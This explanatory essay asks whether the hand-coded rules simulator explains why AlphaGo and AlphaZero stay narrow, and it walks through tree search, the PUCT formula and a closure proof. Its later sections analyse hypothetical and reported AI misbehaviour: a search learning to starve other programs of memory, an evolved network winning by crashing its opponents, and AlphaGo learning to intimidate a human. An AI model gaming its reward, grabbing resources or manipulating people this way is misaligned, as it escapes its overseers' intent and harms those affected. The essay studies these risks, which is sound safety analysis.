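# Do hand-coded rules and tree search explain why AlphaGo and AlphaZero stay within their games?

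## What does it mean to blame the rules for AlphaZero's narrowness?

AlphaGo and AlphaZero are computer programs that play board games better than any human. DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company that Google owns, published them between 2016 and 2018. Both choose their moves by planning, which means they work out what could follow from each available move and pick the one that seems to lead to the best outcome. Neither program does anything except play its games. The version of AlphaZero that beat a world-champion chess program, for example, can only play chess.

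One explanation for why AlphaGo and AlphaZero stay within their games is the *rules simulator*, software that engineers wrote by hand. Each time the programs look ahead, it returns the exact next position, the legal moves and, at the end of a game, the result. A rules simulator for chess can only return chess positions. According to this explanation, the planning therefore stays inside chess, and we can learn nothing from AlphaZero about how a planner would behave without such a restriction.

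Whether the rules explain AlphaZero's narrowness matters beyond board games. AlphaZero is the obvious example for anyone who hopes that a machine can plan at a superhuman level in one domain and leave the rest of the world alone. If the rules simulator would have confined AlphaZero no matter what, its narrowness doesn't support that hope. Writers on advanced AI already use AlphaZero as a stand-in for more general systems in other ways. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) raises the idea that its alien style of play makes it a better model for artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine with the breadth of a human mind), and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses its chess to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

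### How a program looks ahead in a game

A game tree starts from the current position and has a branch for each legal move, then a branch for each reply, and so on to the end of the game. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and about 250 in Go. A game of Go also lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search the whole tree.

DeepMind's programs avoid this problem with two learned functions. A *policy network* gives each move a prior probability, so the search can skip most branches. A *value network* estimates the expected result from a position, so the search can stop long before the game ends. AlphaZero combines both in a single neural network, (p, v) = f(s), which takes a position s and outputs a list p of move probabilities and the expected result v. The search is *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows part of the tree one simulation at a time and runs more simulations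 on promising moves.

The network learns from self-play, in which the program plays both sides of the board. After the games, the training procedure adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), π is the list of move probabilities produced by the search, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network. The first term pulls the network's value estimate towards z. The second pulls the network's own move probabilities towards π, and the third only keeps the numbers in θ from growing too large. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from.

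### From AlphaGo to MuZero

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which was given the rules of Go and records of games between human experts. Its policy network learned to predict the experts' moves and then improved through self-play, while its value network learned to predict the winner. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

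AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (October 2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program the rules and the stones on the board and started it from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

AlphaZero applied the same approach to other games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and trained it for 9, 12 and 34 hours respectively. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to the champion chess program Stockfish, lost eight to the champion shogi program Elmo, and won 60 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The peer-reviewed version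 of the paper appeared in *Science* in December 2018.

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules simulator inside the search with a *learned model*, a neural network that learns to predict what follows an action. The resulting system, MuZero, matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

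### Three things that "narrow" can mean

People who disagree about whether these systems are narrow are often talking about different properties, so the following three views can all be right. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to be both general and strong. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) classifies Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, as narrow AI, but calls AlphaGo Zero's abilities potentially generalizable, while describing real general intelligence as still a long way off. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus describes a family of programs whose built-in features restrict each one to a single game.

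The *range of the method* is the set of problems on which engineers can use a given training and search procedure. AlphaZero's range is fairly wide. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, the same network architecture and nearly the same settings for all three games, changing only the amount of random exploration to suit the typical number of legal moves. Moving to a new game of the same kind is mostly routine work. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists four things engineers would have to replace: the rules, the scoring convention, the 19 × 19 input image and the use of Go's symmetries.

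The *range of the trained agent* is the set of tasks that one trained network can do without retraining. By this measure, AlphaZero is about as narrow as a system can be. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the networks differ in the size of their inputs and outputs. The chess network takes in an 8 × 8 board with 119 layers of features and assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible moves. The shogi network takes in a 9 × 9 board with 362 layers and covers 11,259 moves. The chess network has no output for putting a captured piece back on the board, which shogi allows.

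The *scope of the plans* is the set of events that the search can represent and compare when it chooses a move. AlphaZero's search can compare a queen sacrifice with a quiet pawn move, but not with tiring the opponent out, because a chess position includes no information about how tired the opponent is.

A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. AlphaZero's method is fairly general, but each agent it trains plays only one game. A human professional who knew nothing but chess would also be a narrow agent, but could still plan to unsettle an opponent by arriving late or staring across the table. Safety worries about powerful planners are mostly about this breadth of planning, where a system has one small goal but its plans can involve anything in the world. Evidence that AlphaZero cannot play shogi after learning chess, or that its algorithm works on many games, therefore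 does little to settle those worries.

### The objection in a strong and a weak version

Set out as an argument, the *simulator objection* goes like this:

1. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching a tree of future positions.
2. A rules simulator computes every position in that tree, and it can compute nothing except positions of the game.
3. So no plan that AlphaZero compares can contain anything outside the game, whatever its network has learned.
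4. So AlphaZero is narrow because of the simulator and not because of how learned planning works, and it is no evidence that strong planning stays narrow.

The step from 3 to 4 covers two claims that need separate treatment.

The strong version of the claim is that the simulator is *the* cause of the narrowness. If that is true, removing the simulator and keeping everything else should make the system broader. If the system stays exactly as narrow as before, the strong version is wrong.

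The weak version holds only that the simulator would have been enough by itself to confine AlphaZero, and makes no such prediction. If it is right, AlphaZero's good behaviour is no evidence about whether learned planners tend to reach beyond the task they trained on. The simulator would keep AlphaZero inside chess whether or not learned planners have that tendency, so the observation that it stayed there has probability one under both hypotheses. By Bayes' theorem, an observation that is equally probable under two hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them, however many games AlphaZero plays.

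The weak version is much harder to refute, and it is the one that undermines the hopeful reading. But it depends on step 3 being entirely true, and step 3 is about the scope of the plans. We would need separate arguments to show that the simulator would be enough to keep the trained agent to one game, or to limit the problems on which engineers can use the method.

### Who has argued it

Most published critics make only part of the objection, usually about where the method can be applied. DeepMind's own researchers are among them. When they introduced MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that the successful lookahead planners all rely on known dynamics, either the rules of a game or an accurate simulator, and that this prevents their direct use in robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants. That complaint is about where engineers can apply such planners, and it leaves open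 what a planner would do with a simulator of something bigger than a game.

The roboticist Gregory Stein comes closer to step 2 in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018). He pointed out that AlphaZero has to construct future board states explicitly and cannot learn to plan in the abstract. Constructing those states is trivial in chess and Go, but extremely hard for a robot finding its way out of an unfamiliar building, where nobody can list the obstacles in advance. Stein's point applies to AlphaZero but not to its successor MuZero, which appeared a year later and whose internal states need not reproduce the board.

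In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that AlphaZero's ideas "generalize readily" because games are very unusual. This supports blaming the rules less directly than it first appears to, because he went on to discuss the difficulty of specifying a goal. A chess program has a score to maximize, while a self-driving car needs an objective that weighs speed against the law and the value of human life, and writing that objective down is a large part of the work. He gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose objective was to engage people and which learned to produce racist insults because they did this best. Other researchers in the article discussed simulation. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, observed that all these results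 came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world", and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal stressed how far a learned, estimated model falls short of a true one when reality is complex.

Later results only partly support Domingos's doubt. Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* reports that later versions of AlphaZero found faster algorithms for sorting, hashing and matrix multiplication. The method works beyond games, but these problems are still much like games, because a computer can work out the effect of each step exactly and measure success with a number.

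Marcus makes the most detailed case, though he was disputing a different claim, DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. He set out to show how much its engineers had built in. He treats cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing a problem, innate knowledge, and experience. A real blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three. The AlphaGo programs have tree search, network layers suited to patterns on a grid, the structure of the board, and the rules built in. A person can learn the rules of a new game quickly, play on a board of another size, or say where to move to lose territory deliberately. Marcus pointed out that these programs could do none of these things, and that nobody had shown any transfer from one game to another.

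This is often the kind of evidence needed to support the simulator objection, but it does not single out the simulator. Marcus blames all the built-in machinery together. One of his forecasts has also turned out partly wrong. He expected that handling both Atari games and board games would take more built-in machinery than either kind of system had used alone. MuZero handled both with a tree search that no longer had the rules built in.

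### Several causes, each of them enough

The rules simulator is only one of several features that could explain AlphaZero's narrowness. AlphaZero trained only on games of self-play (44 million for chess), so its network had no data about anything else. Its reward depended only on the result of the game, so training never favoured a network for any effect outside the game. Its inputs and outputs also have a fixed format, so it cannot receive information about the wider world and can act on it only by making legal moves.

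Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when several causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. For example, a lamp might be unplugged and also have a burnt-out bulb. If someone plugs it in and it stays dark, they have shown that being unplugged wasn't the only problem, but not that a lamp can work unplugged.

If AlphaZero's narrowness is like that, the strong version of the objection fails, because removing the simulator would leave the other causes in place. The weak version survives. The possible causes also have different implications for the hopeful reading. Engineers can build a rules simulator only where they can write down the rules, which excludes most of the world, but they choose the training data and reward for every learned planner. If narrow training data and a narrow reward are enough to keep a planner on its task, that would support the idea that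 superhuman planning can stay in one domain. AlphaZero cannot provide this evidence because its simulator masks the effect of the data and reward. The evidence has to come from systems in which somebody has removed the search, changed the rules or replaced the simulator with a learned model.

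## Where do the hand-coded rules enter AlphaGo and AlphaZero?

A game program can contain two kinds of hand-coded rules. The rules of the game determine which moves are legal, what each move does to the board and who has won. Rules of thumb, such as "a rook is worth five pawns", help a program distinguish good moves from bad ones. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat, relied on both. Its programmers gave it point values for the pieces, formulas for pawn structure and king safety, a book of openings, and a table of perfect moves for every position with six or fewer pieces.

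AlphaZero has no rules of thumb. DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, an announcement of the full results, describes a neural network and general-purpose algorithms that start with only the basic rules of each game. The simulator objection is therefore only about those rules. They enter the program at several points, some inside the search and some outside it.

### One simulation, step by step

Before each move in its training games, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows moves through the tree that earlier simulations have built, adds one new position, and updates the statistics along its path. Each position in the tree is a node, and each move out of it is an edge. Each edge stores a prior probability, the number of simulations that have passed through it, and the total and average of the values they returned.

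During *selection*, the search picks a move at every node it passes through. It takes the move with the highest score under a formula known as PUCT:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position and a is one of its legal moves. Q(s, a) is the average value from earlier simulations that played a in s, and N(s, a) is the number of those simulations. P(s, a) is the network's prior probability for a. Σ_b N(s, b) is the total number of visits to all legal moves b in s, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

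Q(s, a) is high for moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks each time the search visits the move. The search therefore mostly follows the network's priors at first and the average values later. Schrittwieser and colleagues, who reused AlphaZero's constants for the board games in MuZero, set c at 1.25 and let it rise slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800 visits.

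*Expansion* happens when a simulation picks a move that leads to a position not yet in the tree. The rules simulator computes that position, and the search adds it as a new node.

In the *evaluation*, the network computes priors and a value v for the new position. The search stores the priors on the new node's outgoing edges, whose visit counts start at zero.

In the last stage, *backup*, the search goes back along the path to the current position. At each edge it adds one to the visit count, adds the new value to the total and recalculates the average. It flips the sign of the value at every step, because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. Instead of averaging, traditional chess programs assume the best reply at every level, so one badly misjudged position can decide the choice of move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions lets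 the network's errors partly cancel out.

After the last simulation in a match, AlphaZero plays the most-visited move. In training, it picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, which makes the games more varied. The search keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move and continues from there.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and ten simulations have already passed through it. The numbers here are invented.

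| Move | Average value Q | Prior P | Visits N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 6 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.6 | 3 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1 |

With c = 1.25, the part of the bonus that all three moves share is 1.25 × √10 = 3.9528. The scores are:

- A: 0.50 + 3.9528 × 0.2 / 7 = 0.50 + 0.113 = 0.613
- B: 0.40 + 3.9528 × 0.6 / 4 = 0.40 + 0.593 = 0.993
- C: 0.10 + 3.9528 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.10 + 0.395 = 0.495

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation goes through B because B has a high prior and only three visits. Suppose this simulation returns a value of −0.2. The total for B falls from 1.20 to 1.00, which over four visits gives an average of 0.25. The shared part of the bonus is now 1.25 × √11 = 4.1458:

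- A: 0.50 + 4.1458 × 0.2 / 7 = 0.618
- B: 0.25 + 4.1458 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.747
- C: 0.10 + 4.1458 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.515

B is still ahead, so the search tries it again and gets another −0.2. The total for B is now 0.80 over five visits, an average of 0.16, and the shared part is 1.25 × √12 = 4.3301:

- A: 0.50 + 4.3301 × 0.2 / 7 = 0.624
- B: 0.16 + 4.3301 × 0.6 / 6 = 0.593
- C: 0.10 + 4.3301 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.533

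The search now selects A, because two bad results have lowered B's score while A's has hardly changed. If both simulations had returned 0.4 instead, B would have scored 0.833 and the search would have stayed with B.

Real searches change direction in the same way. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows one of AlphaZero's searches from a game against Stockfish as it grew from a hundred simulations to a million. The search explored advancing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually played a pawn to d5 instead.

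### Where the search uses the rules

Most of the work in this example needs no knowledge of any game. Selection and backup only handle numbers, which is why DeepMind could use the same search for chess, shogi and Go. In an appendix to the MuZero paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues identify three places where the search in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero does depend on the rules:

1. **Next positions.** When the search expands a move, the rules simulator works out the position that results. In Go, for example, it takes captured stones off the board.
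2. **Legal moves.** The simulator supplies the legal moves at every node. The network gives a probability to every move in its output format, so the search sets the probabilities of the illegal moves to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to one.
3. **The end and result of the game.** The simulator detects when a game is over and who has won. The search goes no further at such a node, and it backs up the true result instead of the network's estimate.

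In this last use, the simulator's result can replace the network's value. Suppose AlphaZero is a queen ahead and the network gives the position a value of 0.9, but the opponent isn't in check and has no legal move. This is stalemate, a draw, so the search backs up 0 instead of 0.9.

The network provides all the other information the search uses about a position. MuZero instead uses learned predictions for all three jobs once its search moves past the current position.

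### Where else the rules enter

When AlphaZero plays against itself, the rules simulator also updates the board after each move and determines the result z. The engineers limited the length of games. A chess or shogi game that goes on too long counts as a draw, and AlphaGo Zero's games of Go stopped after at most 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board.

Engineers who code the rules of Go have to choose between versions of them. Human players end a game by agreeing that it is over and which stones belong to whom, but a computer program needs a more definite rule. Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang* that Go programs train on the Tromp-Taylor rules because they are completely unambiguous. Silver and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor scoring in AlphaGo Zero's search and self-play, but scored its tournament games under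 Chinese rules.

The engineers used the rules again when they designed the format of the network's inputs and outputs. For each of the last eight positions, the chess network receives 14 layers of information: six for one player's types of piece, six for the other's, and two for repetitions. Another seven layers hold the player's colour, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The network needs more than the current board because the right to castle depends on earlier moves and a game can end in a draw by repetition.

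The chess network's outputs cover 73 types of move from each of the 64 squares. Of these, 56 are moves in a straight or diagonal line, 8 are knight moves, and 9 are promotions of a pawn to a piece other than a queen. Silver and colleagues also tried a single list of moves, which slowed training slightly but made almost no difference to the final result. Any format of this kind limits the network to describing chess positions and moves.

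AlphaZero explores by adding random noise to the priors at the current position, so that the search sometimes tries moves with a low prior. Silver and colleagues adjusted the noise parameter for each game, setting it to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go.

AlphaGo Zero also used the symmetries of Go. If you rotate or reflect a Go board, the same moves are still good, so every position has eight equivalent versions. The engineers trained the network on all eight, and the search picked one at random whenever it evaluated a position. AlphaZero doesn't do this because it also plays chess, where pawns only move forwards and castling is different on the two sides of the board. Even without the extra data, AlphaZero became the stronger Go player. In the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues reported that it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero after 13 days of Go training, compared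 with 34 hours of training in the preprint.

### What else AlphaGo had in 2016

The original AlphaGo contained much more human knowledge of Go. Its policy network first learned from 30 million positions played on KGS, an online Go server. Engineers also gave it hand-made features, facts about the position that a program works out in advance. With these features, the network predicted the expert's move in 57.0% of the positions set aside for testing, compared with 55.7% when it had only the raw board and the previous moves. Silver and colleagues found that small improvements in accuracy made the program much stronger.

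AlphaGo had a second way to evaluate a position, the *rollout*, in which the program quickly plays the game to the end and looks at who won. A separate policy chose the moves in rollouts by matching small patterns of stones. It predicted only 24.2% of expert moves, but it took 2 microseconds to choose one, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate v with the result z of the rollout:

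V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

AlphaGo played best with λ = 0.5, which gives equal weight to the value network's estimate and the rollout result. That version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them.

Human games also influenced which branches AlphaGo explored. The engineers had two policy networks, one trained only on human moves and a stronger one that had improved through self-play. The search worked better with the first. Silver and colleagues thought this was probably because people consider a wide range of promising moves, while the stronger network had learned to concentrate on a single best move.

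AlphaGo Zero used no human games, hand-made features or rollouts. Its engineers also removed a standard restriction that stops Go programs from filling in their own eyes, the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. They then played it against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but also had the human games, features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11, so the programs' strength did not come from human knowledge.

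| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules simulator in the search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs and outputs built around the board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetries of Go | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human games | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-made features | Yes | No | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | No | No |

Removing Go-specific knowledge made the method more general, because the same program could then learn chess and shogi. But every version still searched with a simulator of the game's rules, so the scope of its plans stayed the same.

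### How search results become training targets

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its priors and values are meaningless at first. For every position in its self-play games, the program saves the two training targets, which are the search probabilities π (each move's share of the visits) and the game's eventual result z.

In the worked example, the network's priors for A, B and C were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. After twelve simulations, the moves have 6, 5 and 1 visits. If the search stopped there, π would be 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, and training would raise the prior for A and lower those for B and C. The policy part of the training loss, −π · log p, is 1.15 with the old priors and would fall to its minimum of 0.92 if the network matched π exactly. If the network had also given the position a value of 0.3 and the player went on to win, the value part of the loss would be (1 − 0.3)² =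 0.49.

This works because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose by itself. According to the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the search also provides a better target for every move, whereas a program that learned only from wins and losses would have to work out which moves had made the difference.

The search also accounts for most of the computing. For the preprint, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games and 64 second-generation chips to train the networks. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of a 400-game trial before it could replace the one generating the games. AlphaZero has no such trial and continually updates one network.

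Training sets only the network's parameters. Engineers wrote the simulator, the selection formula, the backup procedure, the input and output formats, and the loss. The network learns which legal moves are worth searching and how good a position is, but the search always uses the simulator to determine what a move does.

AlphaZero has no human games to learn from, so all its information about good play ultimately comes from results that the simulator returned. The simulator therefore also produces the training data, which makes it harder to treat the simulator and the narrow training data as separate causes of AlphaZero's narrowness. If engineers removed the simulator from the search but kept it as the referee, the network would still train only on the game.

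### Why every position in the tree is a legal position

We can now prove step 3 of the simulator objection, which holds that no plan AlphaZero compares can contain anything outside the game. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues define a game by a set of positions, a set A(s) of legal moves in each position s, a function f(s, a) that gives the next position, and a reward. The rules simulator is the program that computes A, f and the reward. The proof goes like this:

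1. The tree starts with the current position, which is a legal position of the game.
2. The search can add a node in only one way. It takes a position s that is already in the tree and a move a from A(s), and it adds f(s, a).
3. If s is a legal position and a is a legal move, then f(s, a) is a legal position.
4. So, by induction, every node in the tree is a legal position, however many simulations the search runs.

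This is a *closure argument*. In mathematics, a set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members never leads outside the set. Legal chess positions are closed under legal chess moves.

The proof holds regardless of how good the network is or how much computing power the search has. The network's priors and values affect which legal positions the search visits and how it ranks them, but they cannot add a position that f did not return. With unlimited simulations, this kind of search converges on perfect play, which is still a sequence of legal moves. The proof also covers AlphaGo's rollouts, because the rules determine every position in them.

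The proof assumes that the simulator is correct. Jang mentions that his program recently had a bug involving surrounded stones at the end of a game. If the simulator is faulty, the search plans for the game the code implements, which might not quite be Go. But the search would still have no way to represent anything beyond the simulator's output.

The closure argument therefore settles the scope of AlphaZero's plans, and on this point the simulator objection is right.

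To explain why AlphaZero's network can't translate French or write poetry, we have to look at what it trained on and at the format of its inputs and outputs. The proof can't explain this, because if the same search were attached to a network that could play chess, translate French and write poetry, the proof would still apply and the tree would still contain only chess positions.

The argument also doesn't limit the method's range, because engineers can replace f. If they supply the rules of shogi, the same proof shows that the search stays inside shogi. DeepMind suggested that AlphaZero could master any game of perfect information, in which both players can see everything that matters.

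## Can a search over fixed rules aim at anything outside the game?

The closure argument proves that AlphaZero's search compares only legal positions. But a running program also uses memory, processor time and electricity, none of which appear in a chess position, so it can affect things it cannot represent. Whether AlphaZero could acquire a useful habit of affecting such things depends on what its training rewards as well as what its search can represent.

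### Could a chess program learn to shut down other programs?

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Shah argued that we can't infer that a system has goals just from its intelligence. Shah was responding to the worry that any sufficiently capable AI will relentlessly pursue some goal and protect it from modification.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that chess and Go programs had become superhuman and found plans no human would find, yet nobody had seen one shut down other programs running on its computer to get more computing power and play better. The reader thought a theory of goal-directed AI isn't very useful if it can't explain this. According to another comment, a chess tree search would never find the strategy of shutting down other programs, although an evolutionary algorithm might.

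A third comment described how AlphaZero could do it anyway, without any action that touches another program:

1. The search tree takes up memory, and the engineers forget to limit its size or set the limit wrongly.
2. The computer runs out of memory. The operating system kills a program to free some, and it doesn't always pick the one that caused the problem.
3. With other programs gone, the search has room for more positions, so it plays better.
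4. Training reinforces the habit that led to this. The network learns to make the search spread out early in the game until the other programs die, and then uses the extra memory for the remaining moves.

This story is compatible with the closure argument. Every node in the tree is still a legal chess position, and the search never compares a plan that involves killing a program with one that doesn't. The network would acquire a habit of searching in a certain way because such searches happened to go well. The story is a problem only for people who draw the broader conclusion that nothing outside the game can influence what the program learns to do.

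A reply in the same thread objected that the whole problem depends on how one operating system manages memory. An engineer who thought about memory could prevent the problem by capping the program's use of it, without any theory of goals. That is true, but a proof about an algorithm still can't fully guarantee the behaviour of a computer that runs it, because the proof leaves out the computer's memory, where this problem would arise.

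### What self-play can reward

The third and fourth steps of the story don't fit AlphaZero as DeepMind built it. In training, the search runs exactly 800 simulations per move, so extra memory doesn't lead to more search. The tree is also unlikely to fill the computer's memory. Each simulation adds at most one position, so the search for a move adds at most 800. With about 250 legal moves per position in Go, 800 positions have about 200,000 edges, which take up about 3 megabytes if each edge stores four numbers of four bytes. Matches run on a clock, so more computing power could help there, but AlphaZero doesn't learn from its matches.

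If the engineers had instead let the search use all the memory it could get, training could have favoured a habit of killing other programs only through its two targets, π (the search's move probabilities) and z (the game's result). The moves alone determine z, so killing other programs could change it only by helping one player choose better moves than the other.

Self-play would hardly train the search to aim at anything outside the game. Suppose freeing memory raised a player's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, ignoring draws. If only the player who freed it benefited, that player's average result would rise from 0 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The value network would learn to rate positions that led to freed memory more highly, and the search would start to favor them. But the same network plays both sides, usually on the same machine, so the opponent gets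 the extra memory too. The average result stays close to 0, which gives the value network almost nothing to learn from.

The training procedure also treats the saved values of π and z as fixed numbers, and no term in the loss rewards the network for making more memory available. The commenter who proposed the story conceded part of this, accepting that AlphaZero's network might get only noise from the value estimates, and thought that a variant in which the network directly controls how the tree grows would be more likely to learn the trick.

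This assumes that only the moves decide who won. If the engineers' code also awards a win when the opponent's program crashes or runs out of time, training can reward a crash directly.

### The program that won by crashing its opponents

Joel Lehman and colleagues describe such a case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs. Students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network evolved by repeatedly keeping the networks that won most often and making altered copies of them. The network evolved to play a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so lost the game.

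The evolved network didn't need to represent memory or crashes, and it had no representation of either. Selection was based on wins, and a program won if its opponent crashed. Limiting the network to legal moves wouldn't have prevented this, because on an unlimited board a distant square is as legal as a near one.

Unlike AlphaZero, the evolved player faced separate programs with a weakness it didn't share, so a crash gave it an advantage. The results of its games, unlike AlphaZero's, also depended on what happened inside the computer. AlphaZero's board has a fixed size, so its network has no output for a move that could overwhelm an opponent's memory.

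### Could AlphaGo learn to intimidate a human?

AlphaGo could arrange its stones to spell out a death threat. Every move would be legal, and a frightened opponent might resign. One puzzle from an AI safety forum is why AlphaGo never tries this. It wouldn't start if it had more computing power or a bigger board with room for a longer message.

The explanation is that AlphaGo's search has no way to represent the fear. When it considers a move that completes a letter, the simulator returns a position with one more stone. The search then picks the opponent's reply with the same networks it uses for AlphaGo's own moves. Yudkowsky (2016), a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this point in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* during the match against Lee Sedol. He noted that AlphaGo acts as if it is playing another AlphaGo. It probably had no model of humans and no way to tell that its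 opponent was now a person.

The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned from records of human games, so its search favoured replies that a human expert might play. But it learned only where people put their stones. The inputs to its networks described the board and included nothing about who was playing or how they felt.

One reply to the puzzle attributed it to the training data. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo against a very accurate simulation of a human, it would probably have learned to intimidate fairly well, especially if the simulated human never learned from the experience. This reply counts against the simulator objection because the rules of Go would not have to change. Players are allowed to resign, so the result z would depend partly on how easily the opponent was intimidated. If certain patterns of stones tended to come before resignations, the value network would learn to give those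 patterns high values and the search would steer towards them, even though every node in the tree would still be a legal position.

AlphaGo would be unlikely to find a full death threat in this way. A partial threat would not frighten an opponent, and using stones to make one would usually lose the game, so training could not build up to a full threat through small improvements. It would more plausibly learn to steer towards long, complicated positions, where people make mistakes.

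The weak version of the simulator objection is therefore right only about the scope of the program's plans. A rules simulator alone doesn't prevent a program from learning to exploit people, because that also depends on who the program trains against. Self-play prevents it because the opponent is also a program, which can't be frightened by a pattern of stones.

### What more intelligence or computing power would change

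In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a more intelligent AlphaGo that infers the existence of its operators. Whether this could happen depends on what "more intelligent" means. A longer search alone would not be enough, because it would only visit more Go positions.

Nobody has proved that a much larger network couldn't compute something about the outside world, but training on self-play does very little to encourage this, because the position and the rules already contain almost everything that helps to predict π and z. Even if the network did infer that it had operators, the search couldn't add them to its tree and work out how they would react. To plan around its operators, AlphaGo would need a model of the world that could include them, and its simulator covers only the rules of Go.

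Similar reasoning supports the claim that Deep Blue would not take over the world even with unlimited computing power. Deep Blue looked ahead from the current position, scored the resulting positions and chose the move that led to the best score. Its only options were chess moves. With unlimited computing power it would play perfect chess. It is an even clearer case than AlphaZero because it had no neural network learning from its own games, so it couldn't gradually pick up habits with useful side effects.

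The argument is much weaker when people extend it to other systems whose options can be described just as harmlessly. A language model only ever chooses the next word, and no single word can seize resources, but engineers have connected language models to software that carries out the commands they write. A series of words can then do whatever a person at a keyboard could do. Deep Blue's moves are harmless both because they are all chess moves and because of what happens to them after it chooses them.

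### Is AlphaZero trying to win?

Yudkowsky was less reassuring about the same kind of system. He wrote that people could once explain a chess program's moves by its quirks, such as a tendency to move its queen a lot. As the programs improved, these explanations stopped working, until the only one left was that the move leads to a win. He suggested predicting such a program as if it were a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that will in fact win.

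AlphaGo seemed to Yudkowsky a striking example. Professional players who followed the first two games against Lee thought the position was balanced or even in Lee's favour, but Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had been falling all along. AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so it did not need a visible lead. After AlphaGo played some strange moves and lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky cautioned that "superhuman with bugs" was a better description. But he held that the argument still applied fully to chess programs, which had been far stronger than human players for years.

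His comparison works well for choices between legal moves against an equally strong opponent, but not when the opponent's weaknesses matter. Suppose AlphaGo is losing, and the only move that could save the game is a trap that Lee would fall into but AlphaGo wouldn't. A time machine would select the trap because it tests moves against what Lee actually does. AlphaGo's search would reject it because the simulated opponent finds the right reply. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is an inefficiency, a predictable way in which the program falls short of the best available plan. AlphaGo chooses moves that lead to a win in its simulation, and those moves usually but not always lead to a win against the real opponent.

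*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post, argues from differences of this kind. A chess program doesn't bait weaker opponents into mistakes, protest when an opponent makes an illegal move, or look for more games to win. The post's argument is about utility functions, which assign a score to every outcome. Many utility functions recommend the same legal chess moves as "try to win" but differ on everything else. For example, one might give a high score to checkmate on the simulator's board, and another to a world in which people believe that the program has won. Both recommend the same moves in self-play, so training cannot select the second over the first. Any part of the network that dealt with the real world would also waste capacity.

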